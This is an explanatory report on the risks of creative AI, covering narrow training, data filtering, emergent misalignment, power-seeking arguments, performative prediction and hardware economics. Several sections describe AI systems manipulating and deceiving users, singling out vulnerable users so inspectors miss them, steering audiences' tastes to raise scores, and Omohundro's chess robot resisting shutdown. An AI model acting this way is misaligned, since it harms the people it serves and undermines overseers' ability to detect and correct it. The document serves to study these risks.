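Robot makers also have other sources of video. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that NVIDIA trained its robot world model DreamDojo on 44,000 hours of first-person footage of people before adapting it to particular robots. Keeping film models away from robots would therefore slow robotics only to the extent that film models are better or cheaper than the alternatives.

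### Training a narrow model from the start

The most direct way to limit an AI's competence is to teach it only one subject. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies when this can work. It notes that the best AI systems in any field today are usually fairly good at everything else too, and its experiments offer one possible reason.

In one experiment, small neural networks received strings of ones and zeros. Each of four easy tasks was to determine whether four particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was to do the same for all sixteen of those digits. When 40 networks trained on the easy and hard tasks together, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples. Another 40 networks trained only on the hard task, and none learned it within the same number of examples. A network with broad training probably first learns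 to handle each group of four digits and then combines the four answers.

Creative work may have the same structure. A network might need many clips of people walking and objects falling before it can learn to stage a convincing fight. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say that narrow training works in many real domains. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

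AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is another example. It is extremely useful to biologists but can't hold a conversation. Predicting protein shapes suits narrow training because protein sequences and measured structures contain most of the information the system needs, and scientists can check its predictions against experiments.

Instrumental music has some of the same advantages. A system can learn harmony, rhythm and texture from recordings, and it doesn't need to know how a court works to produce a piano loop. Many music generators take written requests and so need some knowledge of language, but a developer could replace the text box with controls for tempo and mood. Wallpaper patterns and simple game mazes look equally suitable. The comparison with AlphaFold is weaker for songs with lyrics, and it offers little support for narrow training in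 realistic film, novels or interactive characters.

A developer could instead train a general model and then remove what it doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues also tried this by removing artificial neurons, which is known as *pruning*. In their small networks, two skills were often so entangled that a network could partly recover the unwanted one after pruning. A training penalty that favored simpler connections solved this problem in those networks.

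They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialize it in Python programming. This took less data than training an equally good specialist from scratch, which gives companies a practical reason to start with a general model. But after some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, so their method had evidently not found a separate part of the model that handles Python. They did not test how much the pruned model had forgotten about other subjects, which a safety argument would depend on.

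### Removing dangerous knowledge

A competence limit could also be partial. A film AI's knowledge might cover weather, grief and medieval clothing but not malware or viruses. Fine-tuning a general model on film scripts won't achieve this, because it rarely removes the model's existing knowledge. Filtering the original training data works better.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for listed words such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document containing at least two of these words, a little over 8 percent of the main training set. In another version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The models scored close to chance on one test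 of the missing knowledge and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. None of the defenses held when attackers combined further training with supplied documents. So if a thriller writer uploads a laboratory manual as research, a filtered AI may be able to explain it, and the developer would still need to limit the AI's output.

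*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) made the method more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A novel with one page about poison could then stay in the training set without that page. The researchers tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a stand-in for dangerous abilities that their models were too small to show. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did about as well in other subjects as it did without filtering. On medical text, it performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

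Rathi and Radford give the example of people wanting a model that helps write good prose but can't help run a disinformation campaign, which fits creative work almost exactly. Their experiments don't show that filtering could produce such a model. Medicine has its own vocabulary, but a speech that wins over a crowd in a novel may use the same words as one that wins over a real crowd. A developer could probably filter chip design or virology out of an AI novelist's training data without much harm to the novels, but filtering out persuasion would remove much of what novels are about.

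These experiments also removed only one subject, while a full competence limit would have to remove every subject except one. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a proposal from a workshop on AI safety, suggests a way to do this during training. It uses a second network to extract forbidden information from the main network's internal activity, and training changes the main network until the extraction fails. One suggested use is an AI that plays interactive fiction well without understanding human psychology any better than a simple language model does.

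Commenters on the proposal objected that the second network needs a precise definition of what to look for. "Human psychology" may be specific enough to test, but "everything except fiction" is not. One commenter suggested listing what the AI may know instead of what it may not, but noted that the list could easily be too short or too long. Such a list is easy to imagine for composing a piano loop, but for writing a novel it would have to include most fields of knowledge.

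### Narrow training can change behavior broadly

Many developers will instead fine-tune a general model on creative work. The model keeps its general abilities, and its behavior can change far outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. Their main result, as described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), was that models fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws also behaved badly in situations unrelated to code. When the researchers framed nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of this broad misbehavior disappeared. The models had apparently learned from the examples' implied purpose as well as from the code itself.

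The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was already in the model before fine-tuning and was shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehavior from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training caused misbehavior at rates up to 45.4 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies across test questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict where it would appear. A few reassuring answers after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model's behavior is unchanged.

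Fiction is full of liars, poisoners and tyrants, so a developer might worry that an AI trained on their dialogue will start to behave like them. The result with the security course suggests that a clear fictional frame could help, since a poisoner's lines in a play imply a different purpose from the same lines in an advice column. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't test fiction. A developer who fine-tunes a general model to write crime novels should therefore also test how it answers questions about medicine and money.

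## Would an AI that only makes art gain from changing its audience?

A developer often can't keep a creative AI ignorant of the world, so they might try giving it a harmless goal instead. An AI that aims only to make popular songs may still score higher by changing what people like, even though it has no stake in who wins an election. This happens when its score depends on how listeners respond and it keeps collecting that score long enough to benefit from the change.

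### The chess machine

In the best-known argument that a narrow goal can be dangerous, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that the robot would resist being turned off because it can't play chess while it is off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors.

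For a robot whose final goal is chess, money is an *instrumental goal*, useful only because it helps with something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with a wide range of final goals. A loyal audience would also be useful to an AI songwriter.

The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by their predicted results. Part of the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explicitly covers only systems with some ability to model the future effects of their actions. The system must also model the world well enough to connect a power switch or a bank account with its score. It also needs a long *horizon*, the stretch of future over which it adds up that score. A chess robot scored only on its next move gains nothing from saving money.

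Ordinary chess programs have no model of the world outside the game. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined. That space contains only moves and positions, so even with more computing power, the program would never evaluate buying a server as an option.

This objection is much more reassuring about a chess program than about an AI that writes songs. The songwriting AI is scored on how listeners react, and its songs can change those listeners, so it can change its audience while searching only over songs.

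An AI might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would be useful to an AI from the claim that the AI would pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He finds that the leading arguments don't establish a third, stronger claim, that AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

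*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a formal model of agents that maximize expected utility to partly defend instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may predict little about what an agent will do, because the agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

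An AI songwriter is unlikely to have that chance, so these arguments give little reason to expect it to seize servers. Changing listeners' tastes is different, because Thorstad's scruples about the bank wouldn't stop a musician from winning people over to a new style, which musicians do all the time.

### When a model changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation more exactly. Developers normally choose the machine learning model with the smallest average error on a fixed collection of data. The paper studies what happens when the model changes the data. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also mentions recommendations, which shape preferences and therefore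 what people consume.

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on one piece of data, Z. The *performative risk* is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

This risk is the model's average error on the data that the model itself brings about. Because θ appears twice in the formula, a developer can lower the risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call these *learning* and *steering*. Learning means fitting the model to people as they are now, and steering means moving people toward behavior that the model predicts with less error.

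Influencing its audience can improve a system's score even when its only goal is accurate prediction. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same example works for a listener who either finishes a song or skips it. Suppose her chance of finishing is 70 percent, plus a tenth of the amount by which the system's forecast exceeds 50 percent. The accurate forecast is 72.2 percent, because it leads her to finish 72.2 percent of the time. But a forecast of 75 percent scores slightly better, because it raises her actual rate to 72.5 percent, and a listener who finishes more consistently is easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000, even though the forecast is deliberately wrong.

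The honest forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining on the new data would produce the same model again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. But in another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome always contradicts the forecast, so retraining makes the model swing back and forth forever. Listeners who drop a band as soon as it becomes popular could cause the same swings.

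*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the field's purpose as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data that results from using them. A songwriting system could meet that standard by changing its listeners' tastes, so the standard doesn't protect those tastes.

### Two styles of music

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in the basic theory, deploying the same model always leads to the same data, no matter how often it has been deployed before. But tastes build up over time. In a small invented example that includes this effect, a share p of listeners likes style A and the rest like style B. Each round, the system plays one style to everyone, and its score is the share of listeners who like that style. Tastes then move a tenth of the way toward the style just played.

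If p starts at 0.51, a system that considers only the present round plays A, because 0.51 is more than 0.49. Each round of A shrinks the share of B fans by a tenth. After ten rounds that share is 0.49 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, so p has reached about 0.83. The system would have played A even if tastes could not change, so this shift from an almost even split to a large majority is unaimed.

Now suppose p starts at 0.6 and a pleased B listener is worth 1.2 points, perhaps because B fans buy more concert tickets, while a pleased A listener is still worth 1. In the first round, playing A earns 0.6 and playing B earns 0.48. But B's audience grows if the system keeps playing B, and from the sixth round on, always playing B earns more per round than always playing A.

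Over H rounds, always playing A scores H − 4(1 − 0.9ᴴ), and always playing B scores 1.2H − 7.2(1 − 0.9ᴴ).

| Rounds counted | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 3.362 | 3.052 |
| 10 | 7.395 | 7.310 |
| 11 | 8.255 | 8.259 |
| 20 | 16.486 | 17.675 |

A system choosing between these two policies should play A to maximize its total score over ten rounds, and B to maximize it over eleven. Eleven rounds of B reduce the share of A fans from 0.6 to about 0.19. This change in tastes is the reason to choose B, because if tastes were fixed, A would score higher over any number of rounds. The system has no preference for either kind of music, but B fans yield a higher score, so creating them raises the total if there are enough rounds.

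Real listeners get bored, hear music from friends and cancel subscriptions, so the number eleven applies only to the example. The example also assumes one system supplies everything people hear. Suppose instead it supplies a tenth, so that tastes move only a hundredth of the way toward its songs, and the rest of the music leaves tastes alone. Always playing B is then the better strategy only if the system counts at least 104 rounds. Its rivals would also benefit from the new B fans without having given anything up to create them. The incentive to change tastes is therefore much stronger for a dominant platform than for one AI songwriter among hundreds.

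### Selection can take the place of planning

A developer might respond by training the songwriter to consider only its next song, but another part of the training process can restore the longer horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found this in a set of small experiments, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in an algorithm's data that its own behavior causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes crashes rarer. They call an incentive to cause one *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and they wanted to know what would reveal it.

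In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers at each step, and the best guess for both is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, it does worse at that step, but the other number becomes perfectly predictable at the next. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should always defect.

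Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners often failed when the population was large, although each one still trained only for the present step. Those that happened to act in ways that improved their later results tended to rank higher when learners were compared, so they were copied more often and their behavior spread.

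Q-learning, a standard method, failed the second test without any such competition. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it partly credited the current move with a reward the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Some drift in the audience was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. When 20 recommenders competed on accuracy, predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Competition had this effect only above 60 percent accuracy, and it reduced the drift among weaker recommenders. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that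 none could benefit from the changes it had caused, had largely fixed the problem in the two earlier tests but did not work well here.

A music company could set up the same kind of competition without noticing. Suppose it runs twenty versions of an AI songwriter, each trained only to get plays for its next song, and every month replaces the four least popular with copies of the four most popular. If each version has its own listeners, one that gradually gets them used to its style will become more popular, and the company will copy it. If all twenty share their listeners, the other versions benefit too, so the advantage mostly disappears.

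None of the twenty versions has to plan or know anything about the world. The monthly comparison provides the long time horizon, so an AI that could never reason to Omohundro's conclusions may still end up changing its audience. The toy experiments don't show how strong this effect would be with real people, and the 60 percent threshold comes from one simulated news service. But the effect appeared only in the better recommenders, so a developer could easily miss it when testing an early, weak version.

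### Whose taste should count?

Krueger and colleagues would in many settings consider it cheating for a recommender to change its users to make them more predictable. It is harder to say that about art, because people often want an album or a novel to change what they enjoy, and someone who learns to love jazz at forty rarely objects to the change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of an AI's task has states, actions and one fixed reward function, which assigns a score to each step. Their model adds the person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state. The same song can therefore be worth more or less to a listener after such a change.

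Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The AI loses 100 points for the first one, because the old Bob judges it, and gains 100 points for each later one, because the new Bob judges those. Over three or more steps, the AI scores highest by converting him. They argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks from users as they are at each moment.

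They prove a more general result for a simplified case with two reward functions and an irreversible change. Changing the person is optimal over any sufficiently long horizon if it lets the AI get a higher long-run average reward than it could otherwise. The same reasoning applies to playing style B, though tastes change gradually there. Shortening the horizon doesn't fully solve the problem, because clickbait brings immediate reward and the loss of trust comes later.

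Letting the original tastes decide also has problems. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, an AI that serves his original wish will work to keep him one.

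Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective permits the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would prefer to it doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI could therefore do nothing at all. Applied to music, this objective could rule out any song that some future version of the listener would wish she had never heard.

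They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems good. In the songwriter's case, the developer can't distinguish musical education from manipulation by the score alone. After eleven rounds of B, about four fifths of the listeners like B, so a satisfaction survey would look excellent. To judge the influence, the developer would have to know how the listeners came to like B.

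Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work and argue that an AI cannot simply leave people's preferences alone, because people form preferences partly by choosing, using tools and dealing with others. They distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, and want developers to govern how these change, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. By this standard, getting someone to enjoy a new drum sound matters much less than changing her idea of a good life. A developer would need to measure which had happened, but Kanwal and Tran note that asking people about their preferences can change the answers.

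### Evidence from recommenders and chatbots

The best recent evidence concerns systems that choose among existing works. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform in which a "sleep reminder" campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use. Instead, late-night engagement rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. According to Luo, the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender retrained itself on the resulting data.

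This shows that audience and algorithm change each other outside toy models. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm changed anyone's taste. If Luo is right, the recommender learned about demand that already existed rather than steering people toward new tastes.

Netflix ran a much larger experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how the company kept a control group on the old version of its recommender while other subscribers received the improvements. This design can show how better recommendations change what people watch. To find out whether their tastes had changed, researchers would then need to put both groups on the same recommender and see whether their choices still differed.

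The closest evidence for chatbots comes from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. At that rate, an inspector who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

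These results show what such training can teach a model, but not how often models in products learn it. GPT-4o's extreme flattery reached real users, but flattery alone doesn't show whether training rewarded the model for changing people or only for pleasing them.

This evidence applies more to art when the AI gets feedback quickly and can fit a work closely to one person. A recommender gets a reaction every few seconds, whereas a studio that releases three films a year gets almost no feedback to guide its choices. A studio that releases hundreds of micro-dramas and adjusts later episodes to viewers' responses is much more like the recommender. Unlike the recommender, it can also make new works to lead viewers from what they like now to what pays better.

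A finished film is also the same for everyone, so its maker can't flatter 2 percent of the audience while treating the rest properly. An interactive character adapts to one person at a time, so it can single out a few users in this way. If its developer trains it on user approval, it is in nearly the same position as the models that Williams and Carroll tested.

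## Can films, games and music made by an AI change computer hardware?

Films, games and music made by an AI probably can change computer hardware, because video games made by people already have. Players bought so many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw a game's images, that the chips were affordable when AI researchers later used them to train neural networks. Works made by AI also need a lot of computing power, but the amounts reported so far are small compared with what technology companies spend on AI.

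### How game players paid for AI's chips

A game has to work out the color of every pixel on the screen many times a second. Each calculation is simple and most don't depend on each other, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands at once. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which also breaks down into simple, independent calculations. The central processing unit (CPU) that runs an ordinary computer is more flexible but does far fewer calculations at a time.

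NVIDIA, which makes the GeForce line of gaming GPUs, released a programming system called CUDA in 2007 that made the chips much easier to use for other work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that CUDA consumed most of the company's profits when it couldn't afford the expense, and that it reached every computer "on the backs of GeForce" (NVIDIA, 2026). heise online's *Jensen Huang* quotes him saying more bluntly that there would be no CUDA without GeForce and no AI without CUDA.

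Huang sells these chips, so he has a reason to exaggerate their importance. But NVIDIA's finances support his account of who paid. Gaming still brought in 63 percent of the company's revenue in early 2017, according to Market Realist's *Nvidia’s New Revenue Streams* (2017), and Sherwood News reports that data centers became its largest business only in 2022. Fox Business' *NVIDIA Corporation's Gaming Business* argues that all of the company's other major businesses, including data centers, relied on technology it developed for games.

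AI researchers were already benefiting from graphics cards by 2009. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a GeForce GTX 280 graphics card with a dual-core CPU. On a model with 45 million adjustable numbers, the card processed a million training examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The card was 12 to 72 times faster on models of this type, but its advantage was smaller on some others. Moving data on and off the card could take far longer than the calculations, so the researchers kept the whole model in the card's memory and sent examples to it in large batches.

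The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that identifies objects in photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the network was too big for one GTX 580 graphics card with three gigabytes of memory, so they split it across two. Alex Krizhevsky trained it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, and each training run took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, a variant of the network left the right answer out of its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton expected to improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger collections of images.

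Faster chips alone weren't enough to change computer vision. DanNet, another network trained on GPUs, won four image recognition contests in 2011 but didn't change the field, because those contests used smaller collections of images. AlexNet also needed ImageNet's huge set of labeled photographs and decades of research on neural networks. But Hsu reports that almost no leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterward.

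The history of GPUs shows that entertainment can transform computer hardware, and AI along with it, without anyone planning it. Game studios chose monsters and racetracks to please players, and would have made the same choices if GPUs had been useless for AI. But people made those games, so this history isn't evidence of what an AI would do with its own works. The change also took a whole industry and millions of customers, so one AI studio among hundreds would have much less influence on chip makers.

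### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but for a long time they had no suitable chip to run them on. CPUs ran them badly because data travels between a CPU and its memory through a single channel, and training a network with many layers quickly overloaded that channel.

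Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. According to Hooker, these projects didn't last because each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to fund it. Gamers later provided that market for GPUs. Switching to GPUs greatly reduced the hardware researchers needed. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

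GPUs also made some research harder. Capsule networks, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. Game players may therefore have influenced which AI designs researchers pursued, as well as how soon AI improved.

It is hard to say how much sooner AI improved because of gaming chips. Google and other companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, and might eventually have done so even if nobody had played video games. But they had no strong reason to invest until neural networks had proved useful, and gaming chips had made that possible. Hooker acknowledges how difficult it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

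An AI's works could influence hardware in four ways. People may need chips to make or display the works, and the AI's owner may spend the profits on more chips. Other fields may reuse the techniques behind the works, and engineers may try to build a device they saw in a story.

### Chips for making and displaying works

When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, so many people used it that the company temporarily limited requests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its GPUs were melting. Video should usually need more computing power than a picture or a song, since AI Central's *The Shutdown of Sora* describes it as the most energy-intensive form of AI in use.

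Estimates of how much OpenAI's video generator Sora cost the company each day vary widely. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day on making videos. AI Central explains that one analyst reached about that number in November 2025 by multiplying a cost of $1.30 per ten-second clip by 11.3 million clips a day. No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day* gives the much lower figure in its title for the period before the shutdown, when Sora had fewer than 500,000 users.

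Falling use explains only part of the gap, because Sora peaked at about a million daily users. Income from the app explains even less. Outlook Respawn puts total in-app purchases at $2.1 million, although some people also got Sora through a ChatGPT subscription. At least one of the two daily figures is probably far off.

Even the higher figure is small compared with total spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Most of the recent growth in this spending is for AI. The comparison below is rough because it sets running costs, losses and sales against investment.

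| Item | Amount in a year | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sora's running costs, higher estimate | $5.5 billion | 0.8 percent |
| Sora's reported losses, lower figure | $0.4 billion | 0.05 percent |
| China's AI short-drama market, 2026 forecast | about $6 billion | 0.8 percent |
| NVIDIA's gaming revenue, record year | $16 billion | 2.2 percent |

NVIDIA's gaming revenue reached a record $16 billion for the full year, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion*. Gaming is still a large business, but it no longer leads the chip market. NVIDIA has stopped reporting gaming revenue separately and now combines it with revenue from automotive and other products outside data centers, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026).

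Future demand for chips will depend heavily on whether people share the same works. At the analyst's price for Sora, a 90-minute film would cost about $700 if every clip worked on the first try. That is less than a tenth of a cent per person if a million people watch it, but making a different film for each of them would cost about $700 million. Interactive worlds also add to the cost with each user, because they generate new images for as long as each person plays. A popular AI that made personalized or interactive works could therefore need far more chips than one that made ordinary films for a much larger audience.

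### Profits that buy chips

NVIDIA's investment in CUDA is the best evidence that money from entertainment can pay for computing, although that money came from selling chips rather than games. A more direct example would be Prometheus, the AI in Tegmark's story whose films pay for data centers, but it is fictional.

OpenAI's Sora used up money that the company could have spent elsewhere. It did attract Disney, which agreed to license its characters to OpenAI and take a $1 billion stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The deal ended when OpenAI shut Sora down. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) cites a source who said that no money had changed hands.

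Other creative AI businesses may be profitable, but they would have to grow a great deal to matter at this scale. If Chinese studios spent all the revenue forecast for AI short dramas in 2026 on chips, that would equal less than 1 percent of the four American companies' investment. But a single owner could train a dangerous successor with a much smaller sum.

### Techniques that other fields reuse

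Technology developed for game graphics has repeatedly been used in AI, and vice versa. In his 2026 keynote, Huang traced CUDA back to the programmable shader, which let developers write their own programs for coloring pixels. At the same event, NVIDIA introduced DLSS 5, which uses AI to help draw game images. Players who want better graphics may now buy chips that are also better at running AI.

AI video could have a similar effect through robotics, since companies already use world models to control robots or simulate their surroundings. OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that systems that simulate the world would be critical for training AI that deeply understands physical reality. According to Rahul M., Sora's research team was to continue this work for robotics after the shutdown. The techniques may therefore outlast the product, but the team's new assignment is weak evidence that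 any hardware will change.

A popular technique can also influence the design of future chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write software for new kinds of hardware early, partly because the software creates a market for the hardware. If an AI studio had great success with an unusual kind of model, chip makers might design chips for it, making it cheaper for researchers in other fields to use.

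Hooker reports that a next-generation chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to produce, and that it makes financial sense only if people will use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore prefer techniques that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that they may keep improving chips for transformers, the design behind most chatbots, while neglecting text diffusion, an alternative that might eventually work better. Any demand for new hardware created by an AI's films would have to compete with the much larger market for transformer chips.

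### Devices from fiction

A story can also make engineers want to build something. Of the four routes, this is the hardest to demonstrate, because novelists and engineers often work on similar ideas at the same time. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to emphasize the "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, but it had already bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014. The novel clearly influenced the company's name, though its influence on the headsets is much less certain.

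A film might make someone want a pocket-sized supercomputer, but engineers would still have to work out how to make one. If the film included a detailed and correct circuit design, the AI would be doing engineering, and an inspector who understood chips could object to that scene.

### How long would AI take without creative work?

A simple calculation shows how much creative AI might matter to the growth of computing power. Suppose that the world's AI compute grows by a factor g each year and that creative work uses a share s of it. If that share disappeared and growth continued at the same rate, total compute would be 1 − s times as large as before. It would have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to catch up, which would take

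ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, provide a value for g. They studied about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, or doubled about every nine months. Using more chips and using better chips contributed about equally.

| Share used for creative work | Delay if it disappeared |
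|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 days |
| 10 percent | 6 weeks |
| 25 percent | just under 4 months |
| 50 percent | 9 months |
| 90 percent | 2.5 years |

Creative work's share is unknown. The higher estimate for Sora equals less than 1 percent of the four companies' investment, but Sora was only one product, and OpenAI isn't one of the four. The growth rate is also uncertain, because it describes the leading supercomputers and not all the world's chips. Still, creative work would need a very large share before removing it delayed AI by even a year.

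The calculation's biggest weakness is its assumption that growth would continue unchanged. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better computers, which produce more capable AI, which attracts more users and further investment. Without creative work, there would be fewer customers and less investment, and even a small change in growth adds up over time. Suppose creative work has a 10 percent share and removing it also lowers growth from 2.5 to 2.4 times a year. The world would then reach the compute level otherwise expected in five years about four months late, instead of six weeks late. Such a small change in the growth rate is within the study's margin of error, so it would be very hard to detect.

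When chips are scarce, creative work can also slow other AI down. Huang said in March 2026 that OpenAI was "completely compute constrained" and that cloud prices were rising for a type of chip about six years old. A week later, OpenAI announced the end of Sora. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to Sora's use of compute, and Rahul M points out that the company could move the chips to coding, reasoning and text.

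If the supply of chips is fixed and creative work uses a share s of the compute, removing it gives everything else 1/(1 − s) times as much. The same formula can then be used to calculate how much earlier other AI would reach a given amount of compute. With a 10 percent share, coding models would reach it six weeks earlier. So banning AI films could speed up more dangerous AI at first, even if the loss of customers slowed it down over several years. OpenAI may also return to video soon. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, it intends to bring Sora back, and its rivals Google and xAI never stopped working on video.

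### If entertainment were the main use of AI chips

Creative work would matter much more if governments had banned other advanced AI. Studios might then own most of the large *clusters* (groups of chips that work together). If entertainment used 90 percent of AI compute, the formula would give a delay of 2.5 years. That estimate would be too low if chip makers lost most of their customers and stopped developing better products.

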